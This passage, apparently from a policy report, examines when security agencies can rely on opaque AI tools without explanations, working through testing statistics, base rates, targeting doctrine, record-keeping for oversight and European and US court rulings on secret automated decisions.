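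Richer displays also take more time. Officers spent two seconds longer on each pair of faces with the high version of Facewise, which would add about 33 minutes for every 1,000 travellers. The delay might be worthwhile if officers caught more impostors, but the study does not show how many more they would catch, if any.

Whichever remedy an agency chooses, operators may go back to accepting everything the tool produces after a few uneventful months. Supervisors can check for this by occasionally adding cases with known answers to the ordinary queue, including some that the tool gets wrong, and recording how operators handle them. They need to remove each planted case before anyone outside the test acts on it. If an operator accepts 17 of 20 planted errors, the agency may need to give her more time per case, or use the tool for a different task, before it adds another explanation.

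## Deciding when test results can stand in for an explanation

Showing operators an explanation does not reliably stop them from accepting wrong results, so an agency might ask whether it could leave the explanation out and rely on the tool's test results. Some people think good test results are enough, while others think nobody should make a high-stakes decision without reasons a person can follow. A middle view is that the answer depends on how much time there is, whether people can undo the action, and whether independent evidence supports the result.

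### The argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London uses examples from medicine to argue for relying on tests. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Plausible theories have also done serious harm. Surgeons used to remove as much of a cancerous breast as possible, on the theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials disproved the theory. London concludes that where people understand causes poorly, careful testing is a better guide than a good explanation. Preferring a less accurate model because it is easier to follow can then lead to deaths.

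Intelligence agencies have a poor understanding of what causes the events they try to predict. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis* (Blanchard and Taddeo, 2023) cites research that found no valid risk factors for terrorism beyond trivial ones. An explanation of a terrorism risk score could therefore make the causes of terrorism seem better understood than they are.

London sets strict conditions, however. Developers should test a system on several datasets that reflect the variety of real cases, compare it with current practice in a proper trial, and keep checking it once it is in use. People should use it only for the specific decision it was tested on. In one well-known case, a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. They were, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The score accurately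 predicted deaths under hospitals' usual care, but using it to decide who could do without intensive care would have been dangerous.

The same thing could happen in security work. A model trained on past attacks might give low scores to extremists whom the police were already watching, because the police had stopped them from attacking anyone. If an agency ended the surveillance because of those scores, it would remove the reason the scores were low. A test of that exact decision would reveal the problem, but someone has to suspect the problem before designing the test, which is easier if people can read the model.

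### What a perfect test score proves

Suppose a tester runs the message tool on 300 representative cases and it makes no mistakes. Its true error rate may still be above zero. A tool that is wrong once in every 200 messages would get through 300 without a mistake about 22% of the time. To find the highest plausible error rate, *p*, the tester asks what rate would produce a perfect score only 5% of the time:

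(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

She can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick estimate of this limit. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without a mistake, and lowering it to 0.01% about 30,000. A single mistake in the original 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

Whether a 1% error rate is low enough depends on the work. The FBI gets 4,300 calls and tips a day, so that rate would mean up to 43 mistakes daily, which may be tolerable if people read the tips anyway.

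The test also has to include enough examples of what the tool is looking for. If only three of the 300 messages were urgent and the tool caught all three, then by the same calculation it could still be missing up to 63% of urgent messages. The tester can add more urgent messages to measure what share the tool catches, but she then has to allow for how rare they are in real use.

### Why most alerts can be false

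Suppose a border agency screens a million people, of whom 100 are threats. Its tool detects 99% of threats and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 99 threats and 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent people. Only 99 of the 10,098 alerts are right, so someone the tool flags has about a 1% chance of being a threat.

The supplier could still truthfully advertise the tool as 99% accurate. A tool that never flagged anyone would be useless, yet its accuracy would be higher, at 99.99%.

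An alert still raises the chance that a person is a threat from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100, and further checks can raise it much more. The table shows by how much, if each check is as good as the tool and makes mistakes that are independent of the earlier ones.

| Stage | Threats still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
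| After the tool's alert | 99 | 9,999 | About 1% |
| After a second check | 98 | 100 | About 50% |
| After a third check | 97 | 1 | About 99% |

The second check must be independent of the first. If both use the same mistaken record, the second will confirm the mistake, and the chance will stay at about 1%.

Here an explanation can help in a way that more testing cannot, because test results show how often alerts are right in general and the officer has to decide about one traveller. If the screen shows that the tool matched only his name and year of birth, she knows to compare his photograph and place of birth. Those checks could settle whether the alert is right, though the explanation doesn't make it any more likely to be right.

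### When past results are a poor guide

All these calculations assume that future cases will resemble the test cases. If smugglers switch from "tonight" to "after supper", the message tool's error rate will rise even though its last test was accurate. An agency can have staff pose as smugglers and try to get messages past the tool. It should also give test results an expiry date and repeat the test early if the mix of messages changes suddenly.

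The conditions in which a tool is used can differ from those in which it was tested, even when no one is trying to deceive it. Blanchard and Taddeo describe EMBERS, a forecasting system funded by US intelligence that judged the emotional tone of text to predict events such as civil unrest. It relied on a list of English words that American college students had rated for emotion, and "graduate" and "diploma" had some of the highest scores. Its users applied it to Latin America, where a translated word may not carry the same feeling.

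When events are rare, testers have too few cases to work with. By the calculation above, a tool would have to detect about 300 real attackers without missing any before testers could be confident that it detects at least 99% of attackers. Few agencies have records of that many, and attackers from different decades and movements may have little in common. Blanchard and Taddeo found no examples of AI successfully predicting terrorist activity by individuals. They also describe PredictifyMe, a company that claimed it could predict suicide attacks with 72% accuracy. Nobody could verify the claim, and the company collapsed shortly after it began working with the United Nations.

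If an agency follows up only the messages its tool flags, it can partly make up for the missing outcomes by reading a random sample of the rest. But suppose 100,000 messages received low scores, and staff read 300 of them and find nothing urgent. The upper limit on the share of urgent messages is again about 1%, so there could be up to about 1,000 urgent messages among the 100,000.

London's argument is therefore strongest for tools that do a frequent, stable task with answers people can check, such as transcribing calls, and weakest for tools that predict which individual will carry out an attack. The presidential memorandum NSPM-11 requires agencies to test their national security systems, but testing can't show whether a tool's answers are right when nobody knows the correct ones.

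### Whether people can explain themselves

Supporters of testing also argue that people can't fully explain their own decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, accept that people should have some right to an explanation of an algorithm's decision. They object to demanding an account of the model's inner workings, because no one demands that of an official. A loan officer may refuse an applicant partly for looking scruffy and then sincerely blame the applicant's income. Zerilli and colleagues think algorithms should give reasons at the level of "practical reason", meaning the kind people normally use to justify an action. For example, someone might explain that she stayed in on Saturday because she is saving for a house, and an account of what her neurons were doing would not help anyone understand her decision.

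People may also demand more from algorithms because they wrongly believe that they understand how other people make decisions. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people have this false belief, according to Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill restates the double standard argument as two premises in order to reject it. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.

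Both premises are weak in intelligence work. An analyst may be partly wrong about why she reached a judgement, but her colleagues can question her, notice contradictions and learn over the years where she tends to go wrong. Her mistakes also affect only her own cases, while a tool that overrates messages from one web form will do so in every office that uses it.

Even if people and machines were equally opaque, an agency could demand more from both, as the US intelligence community did with its analysts after its failure over Iraq. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend higher standards for algorithms than for people, but only in certain kinds of situation.

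Zerilli and colleagues are still right about the kind of reason an operator needs. The border officer has to justify stopping this traveller, and a description of the network's layers would not help her. She could justify the stop with a fingerprint match, even if nobody could explain why the tool flagged him.

### The argument for models people can follow

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known argument against relying on black boxes. Rudin finds that simple models often do about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful facts in columns, such as age or number of arrests. COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 pieces of information per person. On data from one Florida county, a model with three rules about age, sex and past offences had error rates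 similar to those of COMPAS.

Simple models can lead to better results because people can see what is wrong with them. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team gained far more from reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and trying again.

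Complex models also create more chances for data-entry errors. If each of COMPAS's 130 entries has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms will contain at least one (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A defendant might spot a mistake in a three-rule model but is much less likely to find one among 130 entries when the formula is secret.

Rudin's most important argument for operators is about information a model leaves out. COMPAS does not factor in how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves, and Rudin thinks many may not realise this. An operator who knows that the depot in the rifle message belongs to a film studio has the same problem if the tool gives her only a score of 0.93, because she can't tell whether the score already reflects this.

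Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions only where an equally accurate interpretable model exists, which is a narrower rule than her title suggests. A weaker version would require organisations to report how accurate interpretable models are at the same task. Either rule would affect tools that score travellers or tips more than those that handle speech or images. Rudin wrote that she had never found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box, but the applications she listed were in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance.

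Her reply to worries about evasion also fits security work poorly. She argues that a well-designed score is hard to cheat because the way to improve it is to improve what it measures. That may be true of a credit score, since someone who pays his debts on time is a better borrower. But a smuggler can avoid the word "tonight" and keep smuggling, which is a reason to hide the model from him but not from the operator.

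### What responsibility requires

In 2021, Blasch and colleagues repeated their warning about black boxes as a reason for writing their scorecard, not as a research finding. They still accepted ACT's lack of alternatives. The warning is a good reason to ask questions about an opaque tool, but it doesn't show that every use of one is wrong.

A stronger argument is that someone has to answer for the decision. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. If a commander approves a strike because an AI system recommends it, and she can't say why it was right, her responsibility amounts to little more than taking the blame. Blanchard and Taddeo cite a similar concern about analysts, who need to be able to defend their assessments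 when powerful people disagree. An analyst who can cite only a model's confidence score has a weak defence.

A person can be responsible for a decision without understanding every tool behind it. A pilot can rely on an altimeter without knowing how its circuits work, because engineers have tested it and she can compare it with other instruments. She is responsible for knowing its limits and for noticing when its reading doesn't match the view from the window. An operator can take responsibility for using an opaque tool in the same way, provided she has something to compare its output with.

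### Time, reversibility and corroboration

On the middle view, the need for an explanation depends on how people will use the AI's output. A review of the debate in medicine, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. The British officials in the CETaS exercise made a similar distinction between starting an investigation and taking high-stakes action.

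Blanchard and Taddeo agree with Rudin that agencies should prefer interpretable models, but they also recommend auditing the system, the decisions it feeds into and the organisation using it. People other than the analysts can do much of this auditing, so it need not use up the analysts' time. They also report a recommendation that analysts be able to find other sources that cover a tool's blind spots. They reviewed 131 texts, mostly about the United States, and drew on predictive policing research because there was little on intelligence analysis. Their review is a useful guide to the arguments, but it can't show which safeguards work.

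Corroboration can make an explanation of the model almost unnecessary. Blanchard and Taddeo describe a neural network that searched satellite images of about 35,000 square miles of south-eastern China for missile sites. It was 90% accurate, about the same as human analysts, and worked eighty times faster. An analyst can often confirm whether a marked location has launchers by looking at the image, without knowing what the network responded to. However, checking the marked locations won't reveal sites the network missed.

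An agency partly controls how much time its staff have, which weakens the excuse that time is short. Even at the Iran campaign's pace of about 340 targets a day, twenty reviewers working ten hours each would have had about 35 minutes per target. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports on a September hearing in Washington where critics warned that AI could propose targets faster than people can check them. If that happens, a commander can add reviewers or approve fewer targets.

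An action that the agency can easily reverse may still be hard for the person affected to recover from. An officer can release a traveller after an hour, but the traveller may have missed his flight. Inaction can also cause irreversible harm if the traveller is carrying a bomb. The agency therefore has to compare the harm from acting wrongly with the harm from wrongly failing to act.

The main weakness of this approach is its flexibility. In an emergency, an official who wants to act can persuade himself that time is short and that two reports from the same informant are independent. An agency should therefore decide in advance what evidence each kind of action needs.

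### Reading a message first

Test results are normally enough to justify using a tool that decides which message an operator reads first. If the tool wrongly flags the rifle message, she loses a minute. Under Rudin's rule, the agency should still choose the points table if it were as accurate as the network, but the agency wouldn't need to wait for an explanation of the network before using the network.

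This holds only if someone reads the rest of the queue in time. If the office reads 1,000 of its 5,000 daily messages and deletes the others after a week, the tool's scores determine which 4,000 messages nobody reads. The agency would then need regular random checks of low-scoring messages and a warning about any language or subject the tool handles badly.

The operator needs more than the ranking once she considers sending agents to someone's door. In tests, four in ten flags were false alarms, so she should read the message, find out about the depot and try to identify the sender. Her reasons then come from those facts instead of the score.

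### Stopping a traveller

In the screening example, there were 101 false alarms for every real threat. Acting on an alert alone therefore makes sense only if stopping one threat justifies doing the same thing to 101 innocent people. That might justify ten minutes of questions, although questioning everyone the tool flagged would take officers almost 1,700 hours. It would not justify a night in a cell, and an arrest normally needs legal grounds that concern the particular person.

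The officer needs to know what matched and what the watchlist entry is based on before she does more than ask a few questions. If the entry is secret, the screen could still show that the match is based on a name, not fingerprints. She can then take the passenger's fingerprints or call the office that holds the record. If his flight leaves in 20 minutes and the office doesn't answer, she could search him and his luggage again before letting him board. That would deal with the danger of a weapon on the plane without treating him as guilty.

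A fingerprint match would show only that a traveler is the person on the watchlist. Someone else has to check whether the evidence justifies listing him, preferably before he reaches the airport.

### Approving a target

In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on joint targeting, which sets out how US forces decide what to fire at. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not published it. Bloomberg reviewed it and reported in June that a new chapter about the future describes a move from systems in which a human starts an action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

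The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This doesn't necessarily contradict the doctrine, because the official described current practice and the new chapter is about future use.

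A missing explanation would have a different effect if a person monitored an action instead of starting it. A strike that she has to start won't happen if she isn't convinced. If she only monitors the system, the strike goes ahead unless she finds a reason to stop it in time, so it becomes more likely the less she understands.

Test results alone are a poor basis for approving a planned strike. Suppose, hypothetically, that AI had proposed all of the roughly 13,000 targets in the Iran campaign after making no mistakes in 300 test cases. Up to about 130 of those targets could still have been wrong. According to Lyngaas, AI tools, including Anthropic's Claude, flagged potential targets for commanders, but the number is not public. The law of armed conflict also requires attackers to take feasible precautions to verify a target and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military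 advantage, and an error rate can't replace that weighing.

In February, a US strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Bloomberg gives an estimate of 120 children killed, while Lyngaas cites Iranian state media's figure of at least 168. Some Democrats in Congress have asked whether AI was partly to blame. Neither report establishes that it was, so the strike is not evidence of how often AI gets targets wrong. But it does show that a reviewer of any target needs to know what people use the building for now. She wouldn't learn that from a heat map over the roof or from a tool's 99% success rate at recognising naval buildings.

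The doctrine suggests that AI could corroborate information by quickly comparing data from several platforms, which would help if the sources are truly different. Three satellites can all show that a building exists while an old database wrongly describes it as a barracks. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automated check against public maps could flag anomalies for people to review. Such a check could catch a mistake even if nobody understood the model that proposed the target.

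For a planned strike, an opaque system can suggest where to look, but the decision to strike should be based on evidence that people have examined. Someone who has not seen the system's score should review that evidence, because knowing the score encourages people to rely on it too much.

A crew with ten seconds to stop an incoming missile can't read reasons, and waiting could kill everyone on the ship. The commander has to rely on earlier tests, which should include friendly and civilian aircraft, and on strict limits on where and when the system may fire. She should set those limits by describing the action rather than relying on the label "autonomous", because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

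### A procedure for acting without an explanation

An agency can work through the first four steps before it deploys a tool, so operators on shift only have to deal with the last three.

1. Name the exact action that people will take because of the result, and the worst likely harm if the result is wrong. "Support decision-making" is too vague, because it could mean reading a message or bombing a house.
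2. Compare the tool with the best interpretable model for the same task. If they are about equally accurate, use the interpretable one.
3. Check that the tests cover this action, in these conditions, and are recent. If they don't, people may use the result only as a lead to investigate.
4. Work out how often a result like this one is right, allowing for how rare the threat is. Use the upper limit on the error rate, not just the rate the testers happened to observe.
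5. If people can cheaply undo the action, and the person affected would lose little, act on the test results. Keep checking random samples, including cases the tool ignored.
6. If they can't undo it, look for evidence that doesn't come from the tool or its data. The operator should then cover the score and state her reasons for acting. If she has none left, she should not act yet.
7. If there is no time for that, take the mildest action that deals with the danger. Anything irreversible needs rules that a commander or senior official approved beforehand, covering only the emergencies for which the agency has tested the system.

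## Accounting to overseers, courts and affected people when the system is secret

An operator who covers the score and states her reasons takes a useful precaution, but others can check those reasons only if she writes them down. An inspector may not ask about them for a year, or a court for ten years. By then the developers may have replaced the model and the operator may have left. When a system is secret, anyone trying to correct its mistakes depends on what the agency recorded at the time.

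### What to record

The agency needs one set of records for each system.

| System record | What an overseer can check |
|---|---|
| Purpose: permitted uses and users, and the legal authority | Whether staff use the tool for something nobody approved |
| Data: sources, dates, gaps and legal limits on reuse | Whether the agency could lawfully use the data, and whom they misrepresent |
| Tests: cases, conditions, both kinds of error, and date | Whether the tests resemble the real work and are still recent |
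| Waivers: the duty lifted, the reason, the signatory and the end date | Whether a temporary exception has become permanent |
| Changes: each version and what the developers altered | Which decisions a faulty version could have affected |

It needs another set for each decision that affects someone.

| Decision record | What an overseer can check |
|---|---|
| Output, including the score and any runner-up | How often staff overrule the system, and in which cases |
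| Version, settings and the input as it stood that day | Whether a rerun gives the same result, and what changes it |
| Explanation shown on the screen | What the operator knew, and whether the screen misled her |
| Human reasoning, with the other evidence consulted | Whether she made a judgement or only confirmed the output |
| Action taken and what came of it | How often the tool is wrong in use, where anyone can find out |

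Software can fill in most of the second table. It should save the explanation as the operator saw it, because a later version of the system may highlight different words in the same message. The operator has to write the reasoning herself, preferably before she learns how the case turned out, but a sentence or two is enough. If 900 of 1,000 entries read "agree with system", an inspector has good grounds to doubt that people are reviewing the results.

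The agency should also make old entries hard to alter. One common method is to compute a short code, called a hash, from each entry and the hash of the entry before it. Changing an old entry then changes every later hash. If the inspector takes a copy of the latest hash each month, the agency can't secretly rewrite earlier entries. It can still leave entries out, so she should compare the log with separate records of arrests, searches or other events.

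The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep their automatic logs for at least six months. This is too short for secret decisions, since people may take years to discover what happened to them. Keeping the logs longer is risky, because they contain information about innocent people and show what the agency is looking for. The agency can reduce the risk by storing old logs separately and opening them only for complaints, inspections and court cases.

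### Deeks's double black box

Overseers can use records only if they can access and understand them. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that secret AI makes both harder. The two black boxes are national security decision-making, which classification hides from the public, and the AI itself.

Each problem makes the other worse. An inspector who suspects that an operation was unlawful would normally ask the officials why they did it. If they followed a recommendation they can't explain, they can't give a good answer, and secrecy excludes most of the specialists who might find one. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, points to the book's account of how government lawyers would struggle to trace the data behind an algorithm, especially one that a contractor had trained. The book adds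 that members of Congress might not know that analysts had used AI to produce an important report, so they would not know to ask about it.

In *The Double Black Box*, a Just Security essay summarising her argument, Deeks offers several remedies and warns that no single one will be enough. Congress could pass a framework law for high-risk national security AI, modelled on the covert action statute, which requires the president to approve operations and report them to Congress. Failing that, it could require regular reports on how agencies use AI. She also suggests a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff, and a process within the executive for reviewing high-risk tools before agencies use them. Allies and technology companies could also impose some limits, because they often know about secret programmes and the government needs their help.

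Patel, who works at the Brennan Center, agrees about the problem but doubts some of the proposed solutions. Notification laws suit separate events, such as a covert operation, but an AI system may run all day and produce thousands of results. Congress would have to decide which results it wants to hear about. A workable rule might cover new high-risk uses, waivers and serious errors. Patel also doubts that companies will restrain a government they are eager to sell AI to.

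Patel would also have the government publish more. Congress already requires it to consider declassifying important opinions of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews surveillance requests in secret. The public has learned from the redacted opinions how some programmes work and whether agencies obeyed the rules. Patel hoped the inventories of high-impact AI that NSM-25 required could be published in a similar way, but the White House has since replaced that memorandum.

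### Whether cleared overseers are enough

Agencies usually answer such criticism by pointing to overseers who already have clearances. Inspectors general, the congressional intelligence committees and the surveillance court can all see material that would help an adversary if published. On this view, the public doesn't need to see the system because the public's representatives can. This is a good answer to demands for full publication, and Deeks herself would rely heavily on these overseers.

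However, overseers with all the clearances they need can still be misled. In 2009 the surveillance court learnt that the NSA had been checking Americans' phone records against an automated alert list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had met the standard of suspicion the court required. The government had described the list incorrectly to the judges for more than two years, and the NSA later said that no single person there had a complete technical understanding of the system. The list didn't use AI in the current sense.

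The court eventually learned of the problem because the government reported it, and the court then restricted the programme. So cleared oversight can work, but here it depended on the agency noticing its own mistake. Overseers of an AI system need to be able to find mistakes themselves, so they should have technical staff, direct access to the logs, and the power to rerun the system on cases they choose.

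Cleared overseers also have to remain independent. Deeks proposes an expert board on national security AI that might resemble the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The Oversight Board has access to classified programmes and, Patel notes, has reported on face recognition at airports. In January 2025 the Trump administration removed three of its members, leaving it without a quorum. An agency can't fairly rely on cleared overseers for accountability when the government has left their posts empty.

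### Privacy International's investigation

Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published on 3 November 2026, shows how much a determined outsider can learn about intelligence agencies' use of AI without access to their systems. The British campaign group used leaked documents, procurement notices, policy papers and public statements to examine how the agencies use AI and how the law regulates that use, mainly in the United Kingdom.

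It concluded that agencies appear to use AI to gather and make sense of huge amounts of public and private data. The tools can "likely" analyse sentiment, map relationships, track and predict movement, and identify targets. The firmest evidence is about funding and the general purposes for which agencies use AI. In July 2025 the British government gave its National Security Strategic Investment Fund another £330 million over four years for technologies with both civilian and security uses, which may include AI. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and MI6 wrote that their agencies used AI to summarise, generate ideas, find important information and test whether their own operations would stay secret.

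The agencies have been careful not to reveal exactly what they do. Outsiders know that MI6 summarises documents with AI, but not which model it uses, how often the summaries are wrong or whether anyone has acted on a bad one. These are the facts an overseer would most need. GCHQ said in *Pioneering a New National Security*, its paper on AI from about 2021, that it hoped to begin a conversation on the way ahead, but five years later outsiders are still inferring the basic facts from tenders.

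Privacy International suspects that most agencies use AI "with few guardrails or consequences". Its evidence supports its complaint about secrecy better than this suspicion, since strict internal controls could exist without any public trace. But the agencies can hardly expect people to assume that such controls exist. The group had already told the committee in its *Response to the inquiry of the UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* (2025) that the government had missed numerous opportunities over nearly a decade to give AI tools a proper legal basis. In September 2026 the committee called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

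### What an official overseer found in 2026

Official overseers can say more than campaigners, although governments may ignore them. In her report for 2025, Bettina Gayk, the data protection commissioner of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, doubted that the state's new police law was constitutional. The law allows police to combine their records with phone data and many other kinds of data, to use systems that work independently or teach themselves, and to train AI on police data. According to *Automatisierte Datenanalyse in NRW*, an article on the German news site Netzpolitik, Gayk recalled that the state had defended the original powers as a mild intrusion because they involved no AI. She raised objections with the government and the state parliament, and says neither took them into account.

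Other overseers are at an earlier stage. In its 2023/24 work programme, New Zealand's inspector-general of intelligence and security (IGIS) proposed a review of how the agencies use or plan to use AI. IGIS's research paper *Global AI frameworks and regulation* covers the existing rules in preparation for that review. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office checked the Homeland Security inventory in February 2026 and found the required entries, but their presence is little evidence of how well any system works. To check whether a system performs as claimed, an overseer also needs the test results and decision records.

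### European air passengers and self-learning systems

Courts have to decide what happens when an agency cannot or will not give its reasons. The main European ruling is *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 2022), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. An EU directive requires states to process the booking records of everyone flying into or out of the Union. A national unit compares the records with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria", which are patterns thought to indicate terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human rights group challenged the Belgian law that put the directive into effect.

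The judges upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. For example, states may not apply the system to all flights within the EU unless they face a genuine terrorist threat. The court noted that when people reviewed the automated matches from 2018 and 2019, they found at least five in six to be wrong. It therefore required staff to review each match individually before anyone acts against a passenger, and to keep records so others can check whether the processing was lawful.

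The criteria have to be fixed in advance, and the court held that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights "without human intervention or review". It also reasoned, in a passage quoted in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, that because AI is opaque, nobody may be able to tell why a program flagged a particular passenger. A passenger who can't learn the reason can't properly challenge the match, even though the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees an effective remedy in court.

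The scope of the ban is unclear. Verfassungsblog (2023), a German site on constitutional law, called the passage ambiguous and suggested that machine learning may be acceptable under very strict conditions. For instance, developers could train a neural network once and then freeze it so that it could no longer change its own criteria. That would answer the first objection but not the second, because a frozen network can be just as opaque. The safer option for an agency is to use criteria a person can read, and to use machine learning only to suggest new ones for people to review.

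The ruling does not oblige the agency to tell passengers its criteria while it is still handling their cases. But passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work well enough to decide whether to go to court. If they do go to court, the judges must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program operates. Passengers may see these too, unless that would threaten state security.

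A later case shows how this might work for other secrets. An Austrian woman was refused a phone contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check, and the credit company said its method was a trade secret. In February 2025, the CJEU held that she was entitled to an understandable account of how the company had used her data. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. The company had to give any information it claimed was secret to the regulator or court, which would weigh the interests on both sides. The ruling is a sensible model for intelligence agencies, though they have no duty to follow it because the data protection law behind it does not cover national security.

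### Germany's ruling on police data analysis

*Automated data analysis* (2023), a judgment of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht), concerned software that links police records. The state of Hesse bought Palantir's Gotham in 2017 and called it hessenDATA. It combined criminal records, case files, phone data and the contents of seized phones. About 2,100 people had access, and they used it in around 14,000 cases a year. The case files contained information on witnesses, people who had reported crimes and those involved in traffic accidents. Hamburg had a law similar to Hesse's but had not used it.

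The judges treated automated analysis as a separate intrusion from collecting the data, because it can produce new suspicions about people. They considered the intrusion more serious the more data the analysis uses and the harder its methods are to check. If nobody can find and correct the software's errors, they reasoned, the people affected have no real protection and overseers cannot oversee it effectively. They also said that even software with fixed rules can be too complicated for its users to check.

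Police may therefore use the most intrusive kinds of analysis only to protect particularly important interests, such as life or the security of the state, and only when specific facts point to a danger. If a state wants to allow analysis before such a danger exists, its law must strictly limit the data and methods and expressly rule out self-learning systems. These limits must be in the law even if the software is configured cautiously. Hamburg's legislators chose the word "interpretation" instead of "analysis" largely to signal that their system would not learn by itself, but the law didn't prohibit it from doing so. The court struck down Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own.

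The judgment also says a good deal about accountability:

- Police must write down in each case why they are analysing particular datasets to prevent particular crimes.
- Where the legislature leaves the details to the authorities, they must document the general criteria for using the system and publish them.
- Overseers may check a random sample when there are too many cases to read.
- The state may have to monitor complex software over time because of its high error rates.

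Writing reasons for each case would take little time. At two minutes each, 14,000 cases a year would take about 467 hours, or 13 minutes for each person with access to hessenDATA. People rarely find out that police have analysed their data, so few cases reach a judge who could clarify what the law allows. Publishing the general criteria makes up for that missing clarification.

The court did not decide whether Hesse's existing rules on transparency and oversight were good enough, because the complainants had not argued that part in enough detail. Its remarks on those subjects are important guidance, but it did not approve any particular set of safeguards.

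The ruling has not stopped the spread of these tools. Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, describes a wave of new federal and state laws, two of which already face constitutional complaints. Franziska Görlitz of the campaign group GFF explains in *Wer verteidigt unsere Grundrechte?* that the complainants can challenge a law directly because people can't be expected to wait for surveillance they may never hear about. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, objects that bills for the federal police forces leave important questions about human control and legal protection unanswered.

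The ruling concerned police, but in May 2023 Germany's data protection authorities (DSK) called on intelligence services to observe its principles too, in *Verfassungsrechtliche Anforderungen bei automatisierter Datenanalyse durch Polizei und Nachrichtendienste beachten!* (2023). Pfeffer (2026) writes in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* that police tools of this kind already regularly count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, but that many of the constitutional limits are still unsettled.

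### The American no-fly list

American courts have demanded less. The US government uses its no-fly list to keep people it considers a threat from boarding aircraft, and for years it would not tell them whether they were listed. Thirteen US citizens and permanent residents sued, and in *Latif v. Holder* (2014) a federal judge in Oregon ruled that the complaints process was unconstitutional because it did not tell them whether they were on the list or why, which left them no meaningful chance to correct a mistake.

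The government then changed the process. An American who cannot board a flight and complains can now learn whether he is on the list, and may receive an unclassified summary of the reasons if the government thinks it can safely provide one. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), an appeals court found this process adequate for the remaining plaintiffs, although the government had withheld some of its reasons and evidence. The plaintiffs had also objected that the list relied on predictions about individuals that nobody had scientifically tested, but the court did not require the government to publish or prove an error rate.

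People under less severe restrictions have had less success in court. In *Elhady v. Kable* (2021), another appeals court held that delays and extra searches caused by the broader terrorist watchlist did not give travellers a constitutional right to a better complaints process. An AI system that only sends people for more questioning could therefore affect a great many travellers without the government having to explain the decision to any of them.

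The case of Rahinah Ibrahim shows how records can expose mistakes in a secret system. She was a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford when police detained her at San Francisco airport in January 2005. An FBI agent had misread a form that asked him to tick the lists she should not be on, and had ticked the ones she should. He learnt of his mistake only when her lawyers questioned him in 2013, and the judge ordered the government to correct its records the following year. The mistake was simple and involved no algorithm, yet it took nine years to come out and might never have done so if the form had not survived.

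The most recent Supreme Court ruling on the list is *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). The government had taken Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, off the list and argued that his case was over because it had declared that it would not put him back based on what it then knew. The justices unanimously disagreed. The government had not said what he had done to get on the list, so he couldn't know whether doing it again would put him back. The decision let his lawsuit continue but gave him no general right to the reasons. For an AI-assisted watchlist, this means the government may still have to explain the original decision after removing a name.

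### A summary, an advocate or a closed hearing

Courts and legislatures have tried several compromises between full disclosure and none. A *summary*, sometimes called a gist, tells the affected person the main allegation without the sensitive details. A *security-cleared advocate*, who is not the person's ordinary lawyer, sees the secret evidence and argues on the person's behalf. In Britain, the advocate generally needs the court's permission to discuss the case with the person after seeing that evidence. In a *closed hearing*, the judge examines the secret evidence without the person or their own lawyers present.

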